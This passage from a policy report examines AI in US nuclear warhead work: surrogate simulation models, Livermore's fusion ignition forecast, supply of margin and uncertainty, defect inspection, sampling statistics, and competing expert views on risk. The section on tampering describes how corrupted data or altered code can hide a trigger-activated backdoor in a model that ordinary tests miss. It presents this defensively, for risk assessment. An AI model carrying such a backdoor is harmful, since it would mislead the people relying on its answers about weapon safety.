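- **Someone can check the output against the facts.** Technicians can take a warhead apart to confirm a suspected crack, but under current policy they cannot explode one to confirm its performance.
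- **The rest of the system works without AI.** A laboratory that keeps its full simulation codes can switch off a surrogate model, provided that its staff still know how to manage without one.
- **Safeguards limit the worst failure.** NNSA can repair a faulty type of warhead while the military relies on others, unless the same AI error has affected several types.

The effects of AI depend heavily on the task, even within warhead work. Lin's main example of a low-risk use is predictive maintenance, in which AI helps staff replace parts of missiles and weapons just before they fail. He expects errors in this work to cause minor inconvenience. That is reasonable for a part that wears out on a known schedule, but a hidden defect common to all warheads of one type would be much more serious.

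In Lin's scoring, routine management of nuclear forces meets all six conditions, but the decision to use the weapons meets only one, with a reservation. A false alarm in November 1979 shows why he worries most about such decisions. Someone had loaded a training tape into a US warning computer, which then produced data simulating a realistic attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because only information from outside the warning system could reveal the mistake.

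Lin also expects modest gains from AI in warhead work. In his slides he predicts an "incremental improvement in stockpile stewardship", such as somewhat more explosive power for a given weight. He thinks designers have already explored the basic possibilities well, so qualitatively new weapons are unlikely. If he is right, Williams's hopes and many critics' fears are both exaggerated. But Lin made this forecast in 2025, and AI has improved quickly since then.

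In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, agrees that people must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. But he wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an adversary would respond to American actions. In his hypothetical example, a model estimates that destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons would carry a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, and a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat such figures as one input among several. Peters considers it irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict these reactions better than people can.

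Lin would probably object, because he thinks AI is poorly suited to judging intentions, since there is no clear fact to check the answer against. The two agree about who should make the decision but not about what should inform it. Peters's article is evidence that a supporter of nuclear weapons also draws a firm line at launch decisions. It does not discuss the design or maintenance of warheads, so it does not show whether he approves of AI in the laboratories.

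Others also expect the gravest dangers to lie in operations. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned at an Arms Control Association event in September 2026 that the worst risks may come from AI that changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions, even if it has no authority over the weapons (Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists that the federation held in February 2026. It reports that participants thought AI in weapons research might be less risky, while AI that advises on nuclear decisions could bring extreme risks. They advised specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the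 danger, which is very close to Lin's method.

### The case that AI adds risk

Writers who warn about nuclear AI have focused mainly on command and control, so the argument that AI in warhead work threatens stability has to draw on several of them. It rests on three concerns: that laboratories will trust AI too much, that faster design will speed up arms competition, and that rivals who cannot see the work will assume the worst.

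The concern about trust arises because language models sometimes state false things confidently and people tend to defer to computers, a habit psychologists call automation bias. If a model underestimated how much a part had aged and a specialist accepted the result, the laboratory would report a larger margin than the warhead has, or too small an uncertainty, and the President would receive an assurance that the evidence doesn't support. The error might have no visible effect for years.

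A policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to look for such problems before AI spreads further (Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*). Under the proposal, NNSA, Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write one risk framework for both stockpile stewardship and nuclear command and control. Evaluators would measure how often a model makes things up, using data like those it would process in use. They would observe how people work with it in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack it to see whether it leaks secrets or gives corrupted answers.

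The Pentagon's chief AI office would apply the framework with Strategic Command. The AI office and DARPA would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Energy and Defense departments settle military requirements and trade-offs for warheads. The Council has no dedicated AI representation. The fellow argues that unmanaged AI could "undermine an effective deterrent".

The proposal differs from Lin's view mainly on whether warhead work should be under the same system of checks as command and control. Its author rates models of warhead ageing as lower-risk, because that work stays largely inside the Department of Energy, and asks for stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation. The author's specific concern about these models is that an insecure one could leak technical data about nuclear weapons. One reason to include warhead work in the same system is that people could later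 move a support tool into a more sensitive role. The summary of the February meeting recommends barriers against this "function creep", so that any such move requires new tests and approval. Lin sees a related problem, because he thinks policymakers should manage much of this AI but program managers are more likely to introduce it.

However, a single framework that is good at finding errors people make under pressure could miss an error that a whole laboratory accepts over several months. Much of the proposal's detail suits command and control, where operators make urgent judgements and Strategic Command knows their needs best. In warhead work, the harder task is to check a slow technical judgement that nobody can test directly.

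Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, questions whether the usual checks are enough (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*). She warns that earlier safety reviews may have assumed engineers can adequately test a technology, which may no longer be true for AI. Her examples come from intelligence, targeting and advice to decision-makers. The point may apply even more strongly to warheads, since specialists there already work without the most direct test, a nuclear explosion.

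The concern about arms competition starts from plans that do not depend on AI. In May 2026 *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine, described NNSA's new rapid-capabilities programme and signs of three new weapon designs in its budget request (Liang 2026, *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*). The article does not mention AI. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, links AI to these plans, writing that NNSA intends to use it extensively in every aspect of designing and producing warheads, and has begun to do so. NNSA's budget documents support the claim about its intention but describe most of the priority projects as pilots.

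If AI does help the United States build new weapons faster, critics can draw the opposite conclusion from Williams's. A rival cannot know that the United States will use its speed only to respond to others. A country that can field a tailored weapon quickly can also gain an advantage first, so the rival may speed up its own programme. The United States would then take that as proof that it needs to go even faster.

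The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* describes a similar reaction to AI that can track missiles and submarines. A country whose forces can be tracked this way may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and may enlarge its arsenal or strike first in a crisis. Applying this argument to warhead work is an inference, and it is weak in one respect. Finding a submarine directly threatens a country's ability to retaliate, whereas a better warhead usually does so only if it makes an attack on the country's forces more effective.

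Daryl Kimball, who writes for the same association, argues that careless use of AI in military and nuclear operations will add uncertainty to an already unreliable system of deterrence (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). He does not warn about AI in warhead work, but he describes conditions in which mistrust would matter, with the United States, China and Russia all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive, and the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces having expired in February 2026.

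AI in warhead work creates suspicion because a rival sees announcements and budgets but not the models or their results. The rival may overestimate what AI has done for American warheads, or believe the Americans have become dangerously confident, and in a crisis either belief could contribute to escalation. For nuclear operations, Kimball suggests independent audits and regular reports on AI tools. Similar reports on warhead work might reduce suspicion too, but governments would have to decide how much they could reveal without exposing the weapons.

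### The questions in dispute

**Reliability.** Williams's argument works only if specialists can trust a learned model about a weapon they are not allowed to explode. That must hold for new designs as well as old ones, since a quick response is useless if nobody can certify it. Lin's limits suggest that trust should depend on how close a prediction is to existing data and whether anyone can check it. Supporters of the risk framework also worry that people will stop checking.

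There is less disagreement about using AI to detect defects than about the other issues. Lin favours AI for predictive maintenance, and the Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance and anomaly detection among the lower-risk uses to try first. Both judgements are easiest to defend for common faults with many recorded examples. A new kind of ageing has few or no recorded examples, and missing a defect there would do the most harm.

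Williams's argument depends on the total time from a new requirement to a finished warhead, and design is only part of that. Suppose the process takes 15 years, including three for design. If AI makes design ten times faster, the process still takes 12.3 years, and a rival would hardly change its plans. If AI also speeds up certification and production, the argument becomes much stronger, but so does the fear of faster competition.

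**Testing.** AI could reduce the pressure for a nuclear explosive test by helping specialists learn more from old data. It could also increase the pressure if it leads them to designs so unfamiliar that no one can be confident in them based on old data. A test would provide previously unobserved facts, which, as Lin points out, a model cannot supply. Budil's example of the W87-1 does not show whether AI raises or lowers this pressure, because it concerns flight tests, which involve no nuclear explosion.

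A rival that wants a temporary advantage may give up if it sees that the United States can respond quickly, but a rival that fears falling behind may react to the same capability by building more. The United States may not know which kind of rival it faces. If Lin is right that the gains from AI are incremental, using it in warhead work may provoke little reaction by itself. But rivals respond to what they believe, so confident official claims could have an effect even where the tools have achieved little.

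Lin argues that limits on AI in warhead work would be hard to verify, because a satellite can observe missile silos but not the purpose of a computer program, and a determined government could disguise its code even from inspectors. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. It suggests that cooperative agreements might have better prospects where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in other areas of either field. The two positions are partly compatible, because Lin thinks governments could still share concerns and make commitments in principle. They differ more sharply over agreements to give up a useful capability, since each party would need to know whether the other had complied.

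## Whether learned models can be trusted about weapons that are not tested

NNSA has not published accuracy figures for its learned models, so the best public evidence on whether to trust them comes from laser fusion. Livermore has described in some detail the models it built for experiments at the National Ignition Facility, where the physics is also extreme and the simulations slow. Unlike weapons scientists, fusion researchers can check a model's prediction by firing the laser.

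### Building a surrogate

*Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations* (Anderson, Spears and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail one surrogate, which covers experiments in which X-rays crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse.

The Livermore team first chose nine inputs to vary. Some described the design, and others represented uncertain details of the X-rays or possible errors in the code's physics. If another quantity matters but has the same value in every training run, the surrogate will give the same prediction whatever that quantity is.

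The team then ran the simulation 92,630 times with different combinations of inputs. They recorded 28 measurable results from each run, such as the number of neutrons, along with X-ray images. The runs took hundreds of millions of processor-hours but still sampled the possible combinations sparsely. Trying every combination of only four settings for each of the nine inputs would take 4⁹ = 262,144 runs.

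Next they trained a neural network, a program made of many simple calculations linked by connections whose strengths are adjusted during training. One part of the network learned to compress all the results of a run into 32 numbers and to rebuild the results from them. Another part learned to predict those 32 numbers from the nine inputs. Compression helps because the results depend on each other. For example, neutrons and X-rays each give a measurement of the implosion's timing, and the two must roughly agree. In a simplified demonstration, the team instead estimated the errors in the uncompressed results and got some pairs of times that the simulation never produces.

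Anderson and colleagues checked the network by comparing its predictions with simulation runs they had held back from training. An ordinary neural network gives a single answer with no estimate of its error, so they repeated each prediction 1,000 times, with a different small, random part of the network switched off each time, and used the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. They had to choose how much of the network to switch off, so they trained ten versions and kept the one whose spread best matched its actual errors. If a model is well calibrated, a range given with 90 percent confidence contains the simulated result in about 90 of every 100 held-back runs.

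The uncertainty was also larger where there were fewer training runs. For one input, it was about twice as large in one part of the range as in another part with 1.75 times as many runs. Researchers can use the uncertainty to decide where to run more simulations, then retrain the model.

All these checks compare the surrogate with the simulation. As a last step, researchers can adjust the trained surrogate using results from real experiments. They call this transfer learning because the surrogate keeps most of what it learned from simulations and needs only a few experiments to correct it. *Data-driven models for improved preshot predictions of ICF experiments at the NIF* applies the method to inertial confinement fusion (ICF), the technical name for crushing fuel capsules in this way. It reports that standard simulations often disagree with the experiments, and that the corrected model becomes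 more accurate as experimental results accumulate.

### Building physical laws into the training

Training works by reducing the loss, a score of how wrong the network's predictions are. Researchers can add a penalty for breaking a known physical law. The usual formula, which *FINCHES* gives for a model of proteins, is

total loss = data loss + λ × physics loss,

where λ sets how heavily a violation counts.

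Suppose a model has to predict how 100 units of heat divide between two metal blocks, and the simulation gives 55 and 45. One version of the model predicts 58 and 47, and another predicts 58 and 42. The first version has the smaller squared error, 3² + 2² = 13 against 3² + 3² = 18, but its predictions add up to 105 units, which violates conservation of energy. If the loss includes a squared penalty for the extra 5 units, weighted by λ = 0.5, the first version's loss rises to 13 + 0.5 × 25 = 25.5, while the second's stays at 18. Training with this penalty will therefore favour the version that conserves heat.

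*Deep learning for physics* describes how fusion researchers trained networks on simulations under physical constraints and then improved the networks with experimental data. The constraints help most when examples are few, because they rule out many wrong answers that fit the data. *From Pixel Understanding to Semantic Insight*, a review of automatic detection from sensor data, warns that models relying purely on correlations can make predictions that are "statistically plausible but physically inadmissible".

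But a prediction can obey a physical law and still be wrong. A split of 70 and 30 also conserves heat but would be badly wrong here. In addition, researchers can build in only the laws they know. If a simulation lacks some physical effect, a penalty that enforces the simulation's equations will keep that effect out of the surrogate too.

### Speed and inherited errors

In NNSA's 2023 strategy, Ahrens and colleagues wrote that surrogates had run up to a thousand times faster than full simulations, with limited loss of accuracy. At that rate, a ten-hour run would take 36 seconds. The speedup does not seem to include the training runs, which can take a lot of computing time. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes a Livermore analysis that needed about a million evaluations.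 The team trained a surrogate for it on about 30,000 simulations, which cut the number of full simulations for that one analysis by a factor of about 33. The saving grows each time the team reuses the surrogate.

The accuracy claim also covers only how closely the surrogate matches the simulation. Suppose a simulation overestimates some result by 5 units in every run, and a surrogate matches the simulation to within half a unit. The surrogate's error on the held-back runs will be at most 0.5, but its error relative to the true value will be between 4.5 and 5.5. Training it to match the simulation more closely would only bring that second error closer to 5.

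*Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning* reports that the National Ignition Facility carried out more than 120 fusion ignition experiments over eight years without achieving ignition, and that the neutron output was well below what researchers expected. A surrogate that perfectly reproduced the simulations behind those expectations would have been repeatedly too optimistic. Much about the science of nuclear weapons also remains unknown or imperfectly understood despite more than 1,000 explosive tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on the Physics of Nuclear Weapons*, which introduces a 2011 study by the JASON advisory group.

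Weapons scientists reduce errors in their codes by adjusting them to match old tests, and fusion researchers do much the same with past shots. But a code can match old results for the wrong reasons. If it overestimates one effect by 5 units and underestimates another by 5, the errors cancel. In a new design where the second effect is only half as strong, the code might overestimate the total by 2.5 units, and a surrogate trained on its output would reproduce the error.

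### What an extra error does to the margin

The hypothetical part used earlier to explain M/U had a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, so its ratio was 2.5. Now suppose its performance estimate comes from a surrogate that may be wrong by a further 3 points.

If the surrogate's error is independent of the existing uncertainty, the two combine as √(4² + 3²) = 5. The ratio falls to 10/5 = 2.0, a fairly modest reduction for a large gain in speed.

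But the errors may have a common cause. For example, part of the existing uncertainty may come from doubt about one physical effect, and the surrogate may have learned from simulations that mishandle the same effect. The errors then push in the same direction, and the cautious choice is to add them, which gives an uncertainty of 4 + 3 = 7 and lowers the ratio to about 1.4.

An error of 3 points can therefore be tolerable or worrying, depending on how it relates to the other errors. The held-back runs cannot show which, because comparing the surrogate with the simulation does not reveal a bias they share. If nobody suspects the bias, the laboratory will go on reporting a ratio of 2.5 for a part whose real margin may be only 7. Running the surrogate more often does not help either, since every run has the same bias.

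### The ignition forecast

On 5 December 2022 the lasers at Livermore delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first such experiment to produce more fusion energy than the lasers delivered, which is the usual definition of ignition. A few days earlier, a team at the laboratory had used machine learning to estimate the chance of ignition at about one half.

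The forecast started from a record shot in August 2021, which used 1.9 megajoules of laser energy and produced 1.35 megajoules. Livermore then repeated the experiment with the same design. The results varied a great deal, because small differences between capsules and between laser pulses had large effects. Kustowski and colleagues used that variation to predict how a new design would behave:

1. They trained a surrogate on about 30,000 simulations with eight inputs. Most of the inputs described things that can go wrong, such as uneven compression or unwanted material mixing into the fuel.
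2. For each past shot, they searched for the combinations of inputs with which the surrogate reproduced the measurements.
3. They combined the results into a statistical description of how much the faults vary from shot to shot. Their diagram of this step shows four shots, the record and three repeats.
4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and used transfer learning to adapt the surrogate to it. Another 30,000 runs could have taken too long, as they might have only two weeks to make a prediction.
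5. They applied the same pattern of faults to the new design and worked out how often the fusion energy exceeded the laser energy.

People had already chosen the design when the learned model estimated how well it would withstand the usual faults. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) credits Annie Kritcher, who led the modelling of the experiments, with using conventional simulations to find that a thicker capsule would help.

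The laboratory's account gives the new design a 50.2 percent chance of ignition and the 2021 design 17.3 percent. In their slides a year later, Kustowski and colleagues gave 48 percent and 7 percent. The figures for the new design are close, but those for the 2021 design differ by more than a factor of two. Small changes in a model can greatly change the estimated chance of an unlikely result. This matters for warheads because the failures that concern their designers are meant to be unlikely.

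A third figure, 74 percent, comes from the team's 2025 paper in *Science*, as reported in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. Kelli Humbird, who co-wrote the paper, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised a figure from 50 to 70 percent. Gizmodo calls this figure the model's accuracy, but it was probably the predicted chance of ignition. If so, 74 percent is a reassessment the team made after learning the result, and only the estimate of about 50 percent counts as a forecast.

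The team finished the forecast in late November and showed it to the laboratory's leaders, but the laboratory did not publish it before the shot. Budil, Livermore's director, described it at a press conference the week after the experiment as "a better than 50% chance", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. There is no particular reason to doubt this account, though outsiders would have had firmer evidence if the laboratory had published the number first.

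A single success is weak evidence that a 50 percent forecast was accurate, because a failure would have been equally consistent with it. The result does support the team's view that the new design was better than the old one. Ignition was about 2.9 times as likely under their forecast (50.2 percent) as under the assumption that nothing had improved (17.3 percent). But a forecast of 80 percent would have fit the result better still, by a factor of about 1.6.

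The forecast of the energy released is a harder test, because it covers a range of possible results. Brian Spears, who helped lead the work, recalled that the measured value fell towards the upper end of a range to which the model had given a 50 percent probability. Even a perfect model would miss such a range half the time, so a single hit is again weak evidence, and Humbird said in the laboratory's account that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model."

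Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy confirmed the predictions. These shots are better evidence than the famous one, provided the right proportion of results fall inside the predicted ranges. About five out of ten results should fall inside a 50 percent range. If all ten did, the model's uncertainty would probably be too large.

### From fusion capsules to warheads

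The ignition forecast shows that a learned model can make a useful prediction about a complex nuclear experiment before anyone carries it out, but the conditions were favourable. The new design used 8 percent more laser energy and a somewhat thicker capsule, so it was close to one that Livermore had already fired several times. The facility was also carrying out about ten full-scale experiments of this kind a year, each of which could expose a mistake.

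Weapons scientists cannot correct their models with new full-scale tests. Subcritical experiments can correct some parts of a model, but they leave the later stages of an explosion untested. The equipment for these experiments is also behind schedule. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) urges NNSA to carry out experiments at a delayed new facility before fiscal year 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. Until then, modellers will have less new data on plutonium than they had planned for.

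A learned model can also make precise but wrong predictions outside the range of its training data. Anderson and colleagues showed that their model's uncertainty grew where training runs were few, but they showed this only within that range. Suppose that a part's score falls with temperature T as 100 − T²/400, and that engineers have tested it only at 20 and 40 degrees, where it scored 99 and 96. A straight line through both results predicts 91.5 at 70 degrees, above the required 90, but the real score is about 88.

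Searching for better designs makes errors more likely to matter. Suppose a laboratory uses a surrogate to compare 1,000 designs that would all really score 100, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 3. The search will select the design whose score the surrogate overestimates most, and by chance that design will appear to score about 110. If the required score is 90, its margin will seem to be 20 when it is really 10.

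Specialists can catch most of the surrogate model's errors by running the full simulation on the winning design, which leaves only the simulation's own error. This check takes little computation compared with the search, so there is little reason to skip it. It is especially important for the "non-intuitive" component designs that Ahrens and colleagues hope automated searches will find, because an experienced designer is less likely to notice a flaw in an unfamiliar shape.

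Kustowski and colleagues suggest searching for designs that perform both well and consistently from shot to shot. They compared three untested designs, with estimated chances of ignition from 74 to 93 percent. Seeking consistency is sensible because a robust design leaves more room for error. But the estimate of robustness also comes from a surrogate model, and it assumes that the faults seen in one design will affect another in the same way.

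The strategy's interim rule is that high-consequence decisions need either validated solutions or a person in the loop. The fusion work suggests that a model is valid only for a particular purpose and range of inputs, and that a person in the loop adds protection mainly if they can check the model's answer against something else, such as a full simulation or an experiment.

### Old test records and outside review

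The archive of old explosive tests is the closest thing weapons scientists have to a set of real results, and the Department of Energy wants to use AI to search it. Civil nuclear research gives some idea of how language models might help. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes fourteen teams that used them on problems from the control of fusion reactors to radiation damage in materials. It credits the models with synthesizing large bodies of literature and suggesting hypotheses. The teams used them alongside physics-based tools, with careful checks.

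If a language model retrieves the wrong report from an archive, the mistake is usually easy to spot when someone opens the document. Using the model to extract numbers is riskier. Suppose an engineer noted in 1975 that an instrument read 40 but may have been faulty. The model's summary might give the 40 and omit the doubt. If a physicist then adjusts a simulation code to match that number, the mistake can affect every later run and every surrogate trained on those runs. Comparing surrogates with simulations would not reveal it. The laboratories could limit this risk by linking each extracted value to a scan of the original page and having a specialist read that page before anyone uses the value in a code. They would still save most of the time that staff now spend searching.

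Even accurately copied records can mislead. JASON warns in its plutonium study that some statistical analyses are "multivariate, difficult, and risky", especially when they use historical data that were not collected to identify the effect being studied. It recommends clear documentation and rigorous external review before new analyses inform important decisions. The unclassified summary does not mention machine learning, but the warning applies well to it. With dozens of variables in old tests, a learned model can link a pattern to one kind of part when the real cause was a different instrument that happened to be used in the same tests.

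The JASON committee that studied AI in 2023 offers less guidance, because the only public record of its work appears to be the acknowledgement in NNSA's strategy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee thought the rule on validated solutions was adequate, or whether NNSA changed the strategy in response. Even unclassified findings can take a long time to become public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) says that NNSA tried to withhold the summary of the plutonium study, which became public without redactions in August 2026.

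In the 2000s the Department of Energy proposed a "reliable replacement warhead", a new design that it would certify without explosive tests. A JASON review concluded that the department needed more experiments, and more independent review of them, to make a convincing case for the warhead's reliability, as Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily. JASON's doubts did not concern AI. A learned model might help by suggesting which experiments would be most informative, but the department would still have to carry them out.

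### Keeping the skill to disagree

Human checks work only if the people doing them know enough to find mistakes. A designer who was 30 at the last US nuclear explosive test in 1992 is 64 in 2026, so the staff who learned from real explosions are retiring. Their successors learn from simulations, smaller experiments and old records, and AI is now changing how they use all three.

The harm that Lawrence, the Los Alamos scientist, fears from the loss of routine work would appear slowly. Junior physicists learn which results to distrust by setting up simulations, watching them fail and finding out why. If they instead receive finished answers from a surrogate or an agent, they may be more productive this year but less able to challenge such answers in ten years. The laboratory would notice the added productivity at once, but might discover the lost judgment only when it had to work without the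 tool or when the tool was wrong.

AI can also help people learn. NNSA planned a knowledge assistant for new staff, and a fast surrogate lets a beginner try hundreds of changes in an afternoon. But the beginner learns how the surrogate behaves, including its mistakes. Comparing some of the surrogate's answers with those of the full simulation would help correct this.

There is little public evidence on which effect is stronger at the weapons laboratories. Grider's remark about how quickly staff became dependent on language models may be a reason for concern, but it does not show that anyone's judgement has got worse. As a simple precaution, designers could write down their own predictions before they see the model's. Managers could then see whether people still disagree with the model, and how often they are right when they do. Livermore's fusion shots are a good place to try this, because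 the result of each shot soon shows which prediction was more accurate.

### Tampering with models and data

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an adversary could also introduce one deliberately. In its proposal for a risk framework, the Federation of American Scientists warns that corrupted training data or altered code can hide a backdoor in a model, a fault that stays inactive until a particular input triggers it. The warning concerns AI in command and control, but a model of warheads could have the same weakness. Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor because the test cases are unlikely to include the trigger. The proposal adds that large models are so hard to interpret that such faults could spread unnoticed.

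The most damaging change to a model used in warhead work might be a small one whose effects would not look like an attack. If the model slightly overestimated margin, the United States could be left with a defect it did not know about. If it underestimated margin, workers could replace sound parts at great expense.

The laboratories protect their models mainly by isolating them. At Los Alamos, keeping the OpenAI model off the internet makes it much harder for an outsider to send it instructions or copy its answers. Isolation does not protect against a fault that was already in the model when it arrived, and OpenAI trained this one outside the laboratory. A surrogate is less exposed to this risk if the laboratory trains it on its own simulations. Ahrens and colleagues recognised that the need to keep data uncompromised makes it difficult to rely entirely on open or commercial products, yet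 they also planned to adopt standard AI software developed elsewhere. They also wanted sites across the weapons complex to share data more easily. Sharing gives each model more examples, but one corrupted dataset could then mislead several laboratories at once.

NNSA runs the Nuclear Enterprise Assurance programme to prevent, detect and limit deliberate subversion of warheads and of the facilities and tools used to design, test and make them. To cover learned models, the programme would have to track where training data came from and who changed them, as well as protect the finished model. General computer security at the weapons sites has also had problems. GAO, the congressional auditor, made nine recommendations in September 2022 for managing cybersecurity risks. NNSA agreed with all of them but had not fully carried out any by May 2023.

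The best test for both tampering and honest mistakes is to compare the model's answer with a source that an attacker would have had to corrupt separately. That source could be the full physics code, an original paper record, or a model that another laboratory built from different data.

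## Whether AI can find defects and ageing in stored warheads

Inspectors can check a learned model more directly than warhead designers can, because they can cut open a part that the model marks as suspect. The harder problem is that inspectors see only a small sample of warheads, most of which are sound.

NNSA plans to use AI at almost every step of surveillance, but it has not publicly reported relying on AI to judge parts from stored warheads. The tool closest to routine use inspects new parts in a factory.

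### Reading inspection images

Surveillance already produces images that software could analyze. Pantex has a CT system for looking inside pits without damaging them. It uses four cooled astronomy cameras, each of which can take images of 8,000 by 8,000 pixels, according to Pantex's *CoLOSSIS Key to Nondestructive Stockpile Analysis*. NNSA plans to use AI to analyze pit scans, according to its latest budget request.

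*Machine Learning (ML) Infrastructure and Applied Research for Nuclear Deterrence* (Smith, 2019), a set of slides from Sandia, is the most specific public account of machine-learning software for finding defects. Each of Sandia's CT scanners produced about two terabytes of data a week. Smith's team adapted a neural network designed for medical scans, which labels every small block of a 3D image by what it contains. The network found gross defects, and Sandia was moving it towards production use, but detecting fine defects was still a research problem.

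A network of this kind needs labelled examples, which are scarce for rare defects, so the team also tried a method others had developed for retinal scans. In this method, a network learns to generate images of normal parts. When a new scan arrives, the program finds the closest normal image it can generate and highlights whatever doesn't match. In Sandia's components it picked out voids and stray particles. Because the method needs no examples of a defect, it might find a kind of ageing that nobody has recorded. It would also flag harmless oddities and perhaps a change in the scanner. Smith listed finding ageing in stockpile components as a goal rather than a result.

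Sandia National Laboratories' *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* describes the tool nearest to regular use. Operators now use a microscope to search finished ceramic warhead parts for tiny flaws, a skill that takes one to two years to learn. Under the new system, software will highlight suspected flaws on a screen for operators to check. Other new equipment will scan the ceramic blanks so that workers do not spend money finishing flawed ones. Sandia expected both to be running by early autumn, apparently of 2026, and hopes to extend them to other sites. Sandia gave no detection rates.

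These parts are new, and Sandia makes them repeatedly by the same process, so examples of good and bad ones accumulate. But a part that has spent 40 years inside a warhead may have changed in ways that no factory inspector has seen.

Published work on other nuclear materials is also a limited guide to warheads. *Enhancing Nuclear Material Storage* describes networks that find dents and corrosion on storage containers, using both real and simulated images. They performed about as well as such networks do on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. That supports using simulated images where real ones are scarce, but detecting large dents and familiar objects is a poor test of whether a network can detect faint internal cracks. An Oak Ridge algorithm cut the inspection time for 3D-printed nuclear parts by 85 percent, according to BINDT's *New ORNL algorithm enables faster, safer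 inspection of nuclear materials* (2025). The figure measures speed, and a fast inspection can still miss a defect. Pantex and a university partner use other Oak Ridge software to look for defects in 3D-printed metal, but this work also concerns manufacturing, not storage.

### Digital twins and old reports

NNSA's 2023 strategy proposes comparing a part with its digital twin. Engineers would first calculate the reading a sound part of that age should give. Suppose the twin predicts 100, plus or minus 2, and the instrument shows 107. Engineers would then have to find out whether the part has changed, the instrument has drifted, or the twin is wrong.

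NNSA is still developing a "virtual representation" of physical items, with a "full health profile" of data on each one. The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request includes this work. Old warheads are harder to represent this way. Sheldon Larson, who leads a surveillance group at Los Alamos, points out that 3D imaging of components was impossible when factories made the present pits (Coggeshall (2021), in *Weapons surveillance*). A small void in a scan today might be a sign of ageing, or it might have been there since the Cold War. New parts can be scanned when they leave the factory, so a virtual representation should work better for them.

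*The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero* (Fernandez, 2011), a set of slides from Sandia, says that simulations rarely uncover manufacturing defects or unknown ways of failing. A twin built from simulations has the same weakness. If engineers have left a type of corrosion out of the model, the twin can at best show that a reading is odd.

When inspectors find a fault, investigators have to determine its cause, how many warheads have it, and how it affects safety and performance. Ahrens and colleagues hoped that language models with access to classified weapons documents would speed up the search for causes. Los Alamos now has a language model on a classified network, but neither the laboratory nor NNSA has reported using it for this.

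Such a model could help find out how far a fault extends. Suppose it finds a factory log from 1985 that records a contaminated batch of 40 parts. Inspectors could then pull warheads containing those parts instead of choosing at random. They would still have to open some of them, since the log might be wrong or the contamination harmless.

### What a small sample can reveal

If a fraction p of a large group of warheads has a defect, and inspectors pick n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one defective warhead is

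1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a defect in 10 percent of warheads and a sample of 22, this is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives the same figure of 22 for large populations, and 45 for a defect in 5 percent. The calculation gives these chances:

| Share of warheads with the defect | Sample of 22 | Sample of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90% | 99% |
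| 5 percent | 68% | 90% |
| 1 percent | 20% | 36% |

Miguel Santiago Cordoba, a Los Alamos surveillance engineer, told Coggeshall that destructive sampling is enough to give a 90 percent chance of detecting a defect present in 10 percent of warheads within two years. Fernandez had described a similar target ten years earlier, but with a three-year limit.

Better software cannot improve on the figures in the table, because they already assume that inspectors notice every defect in the warheads they examine. If inspectors notice only 70 percent of defects, their chance of finding a defect present in 10 percent of warheads, using a sample of 22, drops from 90 percent to 80. Perfect software would bring it back to 90. For a defect present in 1 percent of warheads, perfect software would raise the chance from 14 percent to only 20. Even with perfect software, inspectors would need a sample of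 about 230 to reach 90 percent.

AI could help indirectly if it made inspection fast enough to examine a larger sample. That depends on how much of the inspection time goes to reading images, because technicians at Pantex have to take each warhead apart before anyone can scan its components, and image-reading software doesn't speed up disassembly.

Small stockpiles need a different calculation because each warhead that inspectors remove changes the odds for the rest. Darby found that one of Sandia's own methods got this wrong. To have 90 percent confidence of detecting a defect present in 10 percent of a group of 20 weapons, inspectors need to sample 14, but the method gave 11.

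If inspectors destructively test 37 of 100 weapons and find no defects, they can be 90 percent confident that no more than five of the original 100 were defective. But all five could be among the 63 that are left, so the test supports a reliability of only about 92 percent for the remaining weapons, compared with 95 percent for the original group.

### False alarms and missed defects

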